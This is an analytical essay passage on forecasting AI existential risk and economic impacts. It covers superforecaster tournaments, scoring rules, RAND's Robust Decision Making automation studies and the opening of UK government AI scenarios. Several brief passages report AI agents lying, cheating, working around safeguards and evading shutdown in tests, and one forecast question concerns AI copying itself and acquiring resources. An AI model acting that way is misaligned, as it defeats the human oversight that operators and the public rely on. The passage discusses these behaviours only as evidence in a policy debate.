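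Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. They argue that Bayesians weighing the evidence should have changed their forecasts, but people looking for support for what they already believed would not, especially when nobody could soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is some decades away.

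The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks forecasting "existential catastrophe", which included extinction and a collapse lasting a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate had little to do with even these changes. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

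Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between their views by only about 5% on average.

The sceptics' own numbers explain much of this. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that they gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, and that it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. If x is their forecast when no such finding appears, consistency requires:

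0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

So x is about 0.09%. A sceptic who is 99% sure that the finding won't appear expects to end up with almost the same forecast he started with. The same is true of any evidence, since anyone who expected a result to raise their forecast on average would already have raised it.

The sceptics also expected powerful AI. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. In a survey after the original tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would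 arrive.

In the smaller group, the two sides even came close to agreeing about the very long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and mass misery, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

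The two groups based these dates on different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both records are real, but neither group could show that its own was the right one to use.

### Who was right in the short run

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known outcomes, by the Forecasting Research Institute's count, which treats each date as a separate question. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities each group gave with what AI went on to achieve.

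| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH** (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score on MMLU** (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| **Score on QuALITY** (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts' probabilities for the four results were 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because a single burst of progress in language models lies behind them all. A factor of about three in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is therefore easier to defend than the factor of about 65 we would get by multiplying the four ratios. This evidence is also about the pace of AI, which was not the two groups'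 main disagreement.

The experts may simply expect technology to move fast. This made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed nothing would change.

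The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how worried they were about 2100. The choice of questions is part of the reason. Morris, who wrote up the tournament's lessons with the institute, notes that the two sides gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions can't show which side is right about extinction.

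The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it launched in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The question and participants differed from the tournament's, but nine months of watching AI improve seem to have brought experts and superforecasters closer together than the tournament's months of argument did.

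The panel may still be too cautious. In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be about three and a half hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Extending METR's four-month doubling time from 1.5 hours would have given a forecast of about 6 hours.

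The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Any single figure would therefore depend heavily on the pace of AI progress, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated.

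### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments acting on the results. In their view, a state that restricts what people can do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept. A forecaster can supply that justification in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here.

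An inductive estimate is what Knight called a statistical probability, and it needs a reference class of similar past cases. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these can show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The dispute over slow change and extinct mammals supports this point, since each side's answer depended largely on the reference class it chose.

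A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model. Astronomers can make one for asteroid impacts, although no human has seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is the comparison between its computation and the brain's, which rests on assumptions with much less support and does not address loss of control.

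That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The tournament's participants wrote long rationales, but few used a quantitative model. One worry was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Such numbers can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, the median chance of extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when people were asked for odds instead of percentages and given different examples. One of the institute's employees replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less easily swayed. That seems right, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would still be larger than the gap between the two groups' medians.

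### What a track record can show

A forecaster who cannot explain a number can still ask people to trust it because of his record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no record of a realistic length would expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows why:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the error adds (q − p)² to the score on average. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. The average penalty is:

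(0.01 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.0001

Another forecaster says 51% about an event whose true chance is 50%:

(0.51 − 0.50)² = 0.0001

The two mistakes receive the same penalty, although the second hardly matters to anyone. If the event is human extinction, the first changes the expected death toll from 8,000 to 80 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

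The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions obscures the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the same kind of calculation gives about 80,000. Checking the low forecasts directly would be quicker still. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and her forecasts are right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none did, we should start to doubt her forecasts. Exaggeration is therefore much easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, provided there are hundreds of comparable events to count. There are none for extinction, so their conclusion still holds in that case.

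They also think scoring rules encourage forecasters to report higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with a wide range of plausible probabilities will prefer the upper end. This distorts forecasts less than it seems to. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should say 0.5%, the average of the two, which is also the number she would need for an expected utility calculation.

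### The replies

Karger's main defence is that policy already rests on forecasts. People who testify to legislators about AI assume that the danger is large enough to matter, but seldom say how large they think it is. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a forecast without a number when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know whether restrictions would increase it. This is the Bayesian objection again, and it is a strong one here. Their best answer is that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. But that only sets a default, which is as open to dispute here as it was in the release decision.

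Explicit numbers also help people understand what others mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. The example supports using numbers at least as well, since without the 15% nobody would have known what her optimism included. Numbers also make forecasts easier to check. Because superforecasters gave figures like 2.3%, the institute could later find that they had underestimated AI. If they had written "unlikely", they could have claimed to be right whatever happened.

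Finally, analysts need numbers to tell whether a disagreement matters. Suppose a policy would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth in a world of eight billion people.

| Chance of extinction without the policy | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|
| **3%** (AI experts) | 24 million |
| **0.38%** (superforecasters) | 3 million |
| **One in a million** | 800 |

Even a very expensive policy looks worthwhile at either group's median probability, but it may not at one in a million. The decision therefore depends little on the long argument between experts and superforecasters, and mostly on whether both groups' estimates are far too high. One sceptic in the follow-up study thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

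The weak part of this calculation is the tenth, which the tournament did not ask anyone to estimate. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed a deeper problem. Astronomers can define the risk from asteroids as what would happen if people did nothing, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making AI controllable as part of building a product that people will buy. Morris and the institute now want to ask how likely a catastrophe is under different policies. Those forecasts would be more useful but even harder to check, because people will see the result of only one policy.

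### Speculation and scientific evidence

Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she says in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) that she was more sympathetic to their essay than most people who share her worries were. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because people are biased and need rules that everyone can accept. This makes science slow. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Even so, Cotra thinks governments that relaxed their standards of evidence would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful AI safety laws.

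She says these standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed". A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. By the time researchers establish a result, it may apply only to models that nobody uses any more.

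Cotra nevertheless hopes that scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time. AI agents have already lied, cheated and worked around safeguards in thousands of public examples that researchers can study. Such research would suit the sceptics in the follow-up study, who were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. It would not produce a probability of extinction, but a government would not need one to require a developer to fix a model that evades shutdown in tests.

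### Technical and political forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor accept governments using forecasts of AI milestones, since forecasters can build up a track record on those. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that even good track records may not be worth much from now on. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes to themselves and then become agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological versions, and chatbots that shift people's political views. The propaganda was milder than he had feared, and the division did not happen. In an interview that Nardo cites, Kokotajlo says he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

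Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it comes from one forecaster and his colleagues, whom people remember because their technical forecasts did well. The tournament's participants were also answering technical questions, and most of them did badly. Kokotajlo, however, was willing to extend a steep trend even when the result sounded absurd. The institute's finding that a simple trend rule beat individual forecasters suggests that this was most of the skill required. If so, Nardo's worry is well founded, because forecasters have no such trend to extend when predicting how voters will react to an AI accident or whether the United States and China will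 negotiate.

### Which AI questions behave like risk

Annual totals of losses come closest to measuring risk. Americans reported $10.3 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert on the institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Forecasters who get such a figure wrong find out within a year or so. Forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons can be checked about as soon. Most past forecasts of these were too low, but people can correct for a known bias.

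This precision usually makes forecasts less relevant to policy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast, but only because the question defines intelligence by performance on graduate exams, a measure they think is of little use to governments.

A serious AI accident is an intermediate case. Engineers and insurers have long records of industrial accidents and cyberattacks, but forecasters have to judge how well those records apply to AI. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70%.

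Most political questions involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but have little basis for the odds they give. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations found that 46% of foreign policy experts expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to do so. The list of outcomes can also omit what actually happens. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released them.

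Extinction is a case of deep uncertainty, because the forecasters disagree about how AI would lead to it and about which past events resemble it. A government using their numbers would do better to treat them as a set of priors, running from almost zero to 12% or more, than to pick one group's median. So far, the forecasters' short-run accuracy gives no reason to exclude any of them from that set, and the next large group of tournament questions will not resolve until 2030.

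## Testing automation policies across thousands of simulated futures: the RAND study

A government that doesn't trust any of the probabilities it is given can instead ask when each of its policies would fail. Around 2000, researchers at RAND developed a method for this called Robust Decision Making (RDM). Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of them. In 2025, Tobias Sytsma of RAND used RDM to compare policies for speeding up or slowing down automation.

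### How the method works

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate RDM with a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked when governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon.

1. Agree on the goal and list the options. Robalino and Lempert wanted to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and compared a carbon tax, a subsidy, and the two together.
2. Build a model that links the options to outcomes. Theirs simulated a population of energy users with differing preferences. The users' decisions affected the whole economy, which then affected what they decided later.
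3. Run the model on many combinations of assumptions. The analysts knew a few inputs well, such as the concentration of carbon in the air before industry (280 parts per million). For others they had only a plausible range. They could not run every combination, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that would represent the rest.
4. Find the conditions under which each option does badly. The analysts measured each option's regret in every future. They found that adding a subsidy to the tax could help if people's preferences varied and the new technologies either improved with scale or became better understood as people adopted them.
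5. Search the combinations left out for counterexamples, improve the options, and start again.

People can use a result like the one in step 4 without agreeing on how likely those conditions are. Anyone who has probabilities can add them at the end. Robalino and Lempert found the combined policy preferable if severe climate damage and departures from textbook economic assumptions about learning and scale were each at least moderately likely. Similarly, the company with the flaw-finding model only had to know which of three bands its probability fell in.

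Lempert and his colleagues have written that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. But they also recommend choosing robust policies, meaning policies with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. They let the user decide what counts as small. There is little evidence yet that the method leads to better long-term decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the existing tests measure how people use and perceive the tools, because the policies will take decades to produce results.

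### Two kinds of automation

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) asks how a government can maintain or speed up economic growth while limiting inequality. He worries that competition between the United States and China will push AI into the economy before anyone has worked out a coherent policy.

His model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people do, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. In a warehouse where robots fetch the shelves and people pack the boxes, a robot that packs boxes would be horizontal automation, and a robot that fetches shelves faster would be vertical automation.

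Sytsma compared 81 packages of government incentives and disincentives for automation. He simulated them across thousands of futures that differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how strongly tasks complement one another. Two tasks are complements if doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the other.

An economy with only two tasks, much simpler than Sytsma's, shows why complementarity matters. Machines do an amount M of one task and workers do an amount L of the other:

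output = (½Mʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r)

The number r measures how easily one task can replace the other. At first M and L are both 1, so output is 1 and workers earn half of it. Then the machines become ten times as productive, while the workers' productivity stays the same.

| | Output | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements (r = −1)** | 1.8 | 91% |
| **In between (r close to 0)** | 3.2 | 50% |
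| **Substitutes (r = ½)** | 4.3 | 24% |

This assumes that employers pay workers for the extra output they add. In the first row, workers have become the bottleneck, so they get most of the income, but output could never exceed 2 however good the machines became. In the last row, the economy grows much more and the workers' share falls by half. A subsidy for better machines could therefore narrow or widen the gap between workers and the owners of machines, depending on a number that economists would have to guess for an AI economy.

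Sytsma scored the packages on income growth, inequality growth, regret, and robustness. In RAND's summary of the study, he defines robustness as "the probability of achieving desired outcomes across scenarios".

### What the simulations favoured

All of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever objective Sytsma used to rank them. This is the study's most useful finding, because politicians who disagree about how much inequality to accept in return for growth could still all support these incentives.

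The packages differed more over horizontal automation. Some strongly encouraged both kinds, while others encouraged vertical automation and held back the spread of automation to new tasks. The better choice depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. Sytsma suggests that policymakers consider an asymmetric approach that strongly rewards vertical automation and moderately constrains horizontal automation, especially if they want to manage inequality while keeping growth at or above its historical rate.

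Many policy packages achieved moderate growth. Far fewer achieved growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy, and even if the government accepted more inequality, those packages worked only under particular technological conditions. So robustness depends partly on ambition. A government has several safe choices if it wants growth to continue roughly as before, but to achieve a transformation it has to bet on how the technology will turn out, which RDM was meant to avoid.

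In RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Impacts* (2025), a newsletter item about the study, Sytsma is optimistic that policymakers "can make informed choices today" without knowing exactly how AI will develop. He thinks they could work through labour organisations, professional standards and the tax system instead of creating new restrictions.

He also calls for research into how to tell the two kinds of automation apart in particular firms or industries, which is harder than it sounds. For example, a company might upgrade the chatbot that answers its customers' simpler questions. The upgrade improves an automated process, but the better chatbot can also answer questions that used to go to staff. If the government subsidised vertical automation, companies would describe all their upgrades that way, and the tax office would need a way to check.

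### Counting futures

RDM is meant for people who have no trustworthy probabilities, so it is awkward for its measure of success to be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the worry that anyone who prefers a policy because it succeeds in more futures is using probabilities without admitting it.

Suppose a policy works whenever some parameter is above 0.1, and all the analysts know is that the parameter lies between 0.01 and 1. If they spread their runs evenly over this range, the policy succeeds in 91% of them:

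(1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.01) = 0.91

But if they do not know even the parameter's order of magnitude, they may prefer to spread the runs evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then as many runs fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1, and the policy succeeds in 50% of the runs. The policy and the economy are the same under both sampling methods, and neither method is a mistake.

The principle of insufficient reason has the same problem, because its answer depends on how people divide up the states. Mogensen and Thorstad point to a 1972 paper in which Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that using their measure of robustness was equivalent to giving every outcome the same probability and maximising expected utility, with a utility of 1 for an acceptable outcome and 0 for any other. An official who picks the package with the highest success rate is doing the same thing, using probabilities that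 come from whoever set up the runs.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer for a version of RDM that counts probability distributions instead of futures. In this version, a policy is robust if its expected result is acceptable under most of the distributions in a set of priors. Savage objected to putting weights on such a set, because someone who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 30% chance of harm is committed to a single probability of 20%. The reply is that this follows only if one of the distributions is correct and the person doesn't know which. But the evidence may be too thin to support any exact probability. The whole set is then the best description of what the person knows, and the weights measure how much of the set favours a policy, not the chance that a given distribution is correct.

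They are not sure that this reply works. RDM's developers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests they think correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures, as Sytsma does, because exactly one of the futures will happen. In that case, Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of covertly using probabilities "harder to evade".

Much of the method is still useful without the percentages. The policy in the example fails below 0.1 with either sampling method, which tells a government what to watch for. Sytsma's finding that the choice between broad and targeted support depends on how hard it is to automate new tasks is the same kind of result. His finding about vertical automation probably doesn't depend much on the sampling either, since it held for every objective, but only another set of runs could confirm this. A claim that a package has an 80%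 chance of meeting its target would deserve much less trust.

### Why settle for "good enough"?

RDM's developers usually combine robustness with satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough. An analyst could instead count the futures in which each policy is the best available. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules by treating each probability distribution in the set as a voter, and the same comparison works if the voters are futures.

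Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If everyone votes for their favourite, the combination wins. But if the combination is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, and the 60% divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40%, although most voters still think it is worse. Letting voters approve every policy that meets a fixed standard prevents this, because most of those who approve of one combination will also approve of the other.

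The problem would be serious in a study with 81 packages, since many of them are bound to be similar. An analyst can also divide any policy into as many versions as they like, so a count of first places partly reflects how finely the analyst divided the policies.

This argument works only if the standard for "good enough" stays fixed. RDM studies normally define it as low regret, but an option's regret depends on which other options are being compared. Adding an emergency shutdown, for example, changed the company's choice from staged release to withholding. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that officials want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad would give this much less weight, especially where a catastrophe is possible. They point out that if the Earth became uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we discovered that nothing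 could have prevented it.

For ordinary economic policy, it seems reasonable to look at both regret, which measures the quality of the choice, and the growth target, which indicates whether people will be better off. If the best possible package in some future yields 1.1% growth, a package that yields 1% has hardly any regret but still misses a 2% target.

Counting successes also treats a near miss and a disaster alike. Suppose one package reaches 2% growth in 90% of futures and causes a depression in the rest, while another reaches 2% in 85% of futures and 1.9% in the rest. The count favours the first, but most finance ministers would prefer the second. Mogensen and Thorstad accept that the case for "good enough" is incomplete. Approving of every acceptable policy may be better than voting only for a favourite, but a voting method that needs no standard of acceptability may be better still.

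### Tools and agents

All the futures in an RDM study can share a single set of equations, and then running more of them does nothing to test the equations. Five months after the automation study, Sytsma published another with a different model. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (2025), Sytsma compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself. Output in the two worlds is:

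- Tool World: K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
- Agent World: K^0.35 × (A × (H + wN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, which grows with investment in computing hardware, and w is the number of workers that each agent can replace. Research, which raises A, works in a similar way. Tools make human researchers more productive, while agents do research themselves. The population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World.

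Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. He also graded the evidence for each input, which more modellers should do.

| Input | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of GDP invested in computing hardware** | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| **Extra research output from AI tools** | 10% to 90% | Weakly grounded |
| **Workers that one agent can replace** | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
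| **Researchers that one agent can replace** | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| **Agents per unit of computing** | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| **First year in which agents can copy themselves** | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |

On average the economy grew by 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% with no further help from AI. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with very high growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates of 4.6% in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Tool World did better in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

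Sytsma admits that Agent World's usual lead is unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as the one limited by the human population. The size of the lead depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can support. This input's range spans a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma does not say whether he sampled it evenly or on a logarithmic scale. Even sampling would put 90% of the runs above 0.001, while logarithmic sampling would put only a third there. That choice could considerably change both the average lead of 3.8 percentage points and the 2%.

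The range may also be lopsided. The most efficient agents in it need about 100 petaFLOP-days of computing, where one petaFLOP-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. If that amount runs an agent for a year, it is close to what a human brain would use in a working year, according to the estimate that both Sytsma and Cotra adopt. The range would then include agents up to 1,000 times less efficient than a brain and almost none that are more efficient.

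The first study recommends moderate limits on machines taking over human tasks, but in the second, that takeover produces nearly all of the extra growth, and a partial takeover achieves little. When AI agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only marginally faster than in Tool World. When they made up more than 90%, growth by 2045 was much faster, although the report variously gives the lead as more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year. According to Sytsma, this is because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and only a huge number of AI researchers can overcome that.

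These results are compatible. The second study does not score policies on inequality, so its results give no reason for restraint. It also treats agents and workers as perfect substitutes, whereas the first varied how well tasks could replace one another. Sytsma notes that research on current AI suggests it complements workers, which fits Tool World better.

Sytsma then estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to justify giving up the extra output before 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. He finds this range surprisingly low, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. Delay also has an economic cost, because having agents that can copy themselves one year earlier is worth about 60% of GDP in the median run, and between 20% and 380% in the middle 90% of runs.

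In the first of these calculations, Sytsma leaves catastrophe out of the simulations and weighs it afterwards. Including it would change the result completely, because in the utility function he uses, zero output is infinitely bad for any planner whose coefficient of risk aversion is 1 or more, as it is in four of his five cases. Such a planner would reject Agent World if it carried any chance of extinction, and so would have the same problem as a regulator who follows maximin.

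### Forecasts from other models

Published forecasts vary far more than the runs of a typical model do. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports estimates that AI will add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. After ten years, the economy would be about 1% larger than it would otherwise have been at the low end of that range, and more than 13 times as large at the high end. Shenk traces the disagreement to three assumptions whose consequences people can already begin to test.

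Sytsma's Tool World, which adds 0.2 percentage points a year, is near the bottom of this range. Sytsma compares that figure with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16 points. *GATE* (2025) is at the other end. In this model, investment in computing and research makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. Its simulations produce explosive growth even though the model includes the cost of expanding quickly.

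Critics can always object that such a model omits some bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* concedes that *GATE* must be missing some, but warns that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable may be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to modellers who stop adding bottlenecks once growth looks exciting.

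A model's structure affects its policy conclusions as well as its forecasts. Sytsma's asymmetric approach assumes that a government can speed up vertical automation while restraining horizontal automation. In *GATE*, machines take over more human tasks because AI has become more capable. If AI develops that way, a subsidy for better AI will also increase the number of jobs it can do, making it hard for the government to encourage one without the other. Even extensive sampling within Sytsma's first model would not reveal this problem if the model treats the two kinds of automation as separate from the start.

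Some omissions make the growth figures too optimistic. Sytsma lists several for his second study, including mass unemployment, political backlash, rivalry between countries and explicit limits on energy. In a later RAND primer, he explains that productivity gains typically lag behind technological breakthroughs, and that gains from AI could require large complementary investments and reorganisation. *Infinite Potential*, to which Sytsma (2026) contributed, examines the political side through 26 games in which participants responded to a severe economic disruption from AI. They discussed what governments would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and control of the technology were all at risk, none of which a growth model of this kind can simulate.

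Public finances are another gap. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) finds that US federal revenue is highly vulnerable to AI that displaces workers. That vulnerability could strengthen the case for restraining horizontal automation, or for taxing something other than wages.

Economists who start from the budget or from workers' incomes also consider different policies. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine how combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for capital would affect federal debt. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, in World Commerce Review, describes their scenarios as ranging from one in which everybody gains proportionally to one in which growth is fastest, many jobs disappear permanently and all the gains go to capital. Dynan and Elmendorf conclude that policies robust to different scenarios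 would be especially valuable, and they consider responses including support for laid-off workers and changes in who owns capital.

*Economic Policy for AGI*, from Google DeepMind, compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under scenarios ranging from mild disruption to the near-disappearance of human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government tops up low incomes. Sytsma's comparison could not have selected that policy, because his 81 packages consist only of incentives and disincentives for automation. Analysts could add it in RDM's last step, when they improve the options and start again.

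## Planning without probabilities: the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

Sytsma could simulate thousands of futures because each one was a set of numbers fed into equations. Nobody has reliable equations for a public backlash against AI or a breakdown in relations between the United States and China, but governments still have to plan for both. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and civil servants on scientific evidence, writes a few detailed accounts of how the world might look in 2030, without giving any of them a probability, and asks departments to test their plans against them.

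The office prepared its first set of scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published it in April 2025. It published a rewritten set in June 2026.

### From 27 unknowns to five futures

Officials consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government for GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The officials began with 27 open questions on topics such as public opinion, access to data and the level of global conflict, then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

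For each of the five uncertainties, the officials described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They narrowed these down with morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many parts that nobody can measure. Analysts check whether each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties could happen together, instead of judging whole futures. The ten outcomes form 40 such pairs. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties have two possible outcomes each.

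The experts thought that open access to the best models fitted best with slow progress, which would give start-ups and open-source developers time to catch up with the big companies. But the officials removed only combinations that seemed particularly implausible, and one of the final scenarios has extremely capable models that are freely available. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five that made the most diverse and interesting set, rather than the five most likely.

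GO-Science also deliberately left out any future that was mostly pleasant. Most of the experts believed that a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios assume that the UK government takes none.

### The 2026 set

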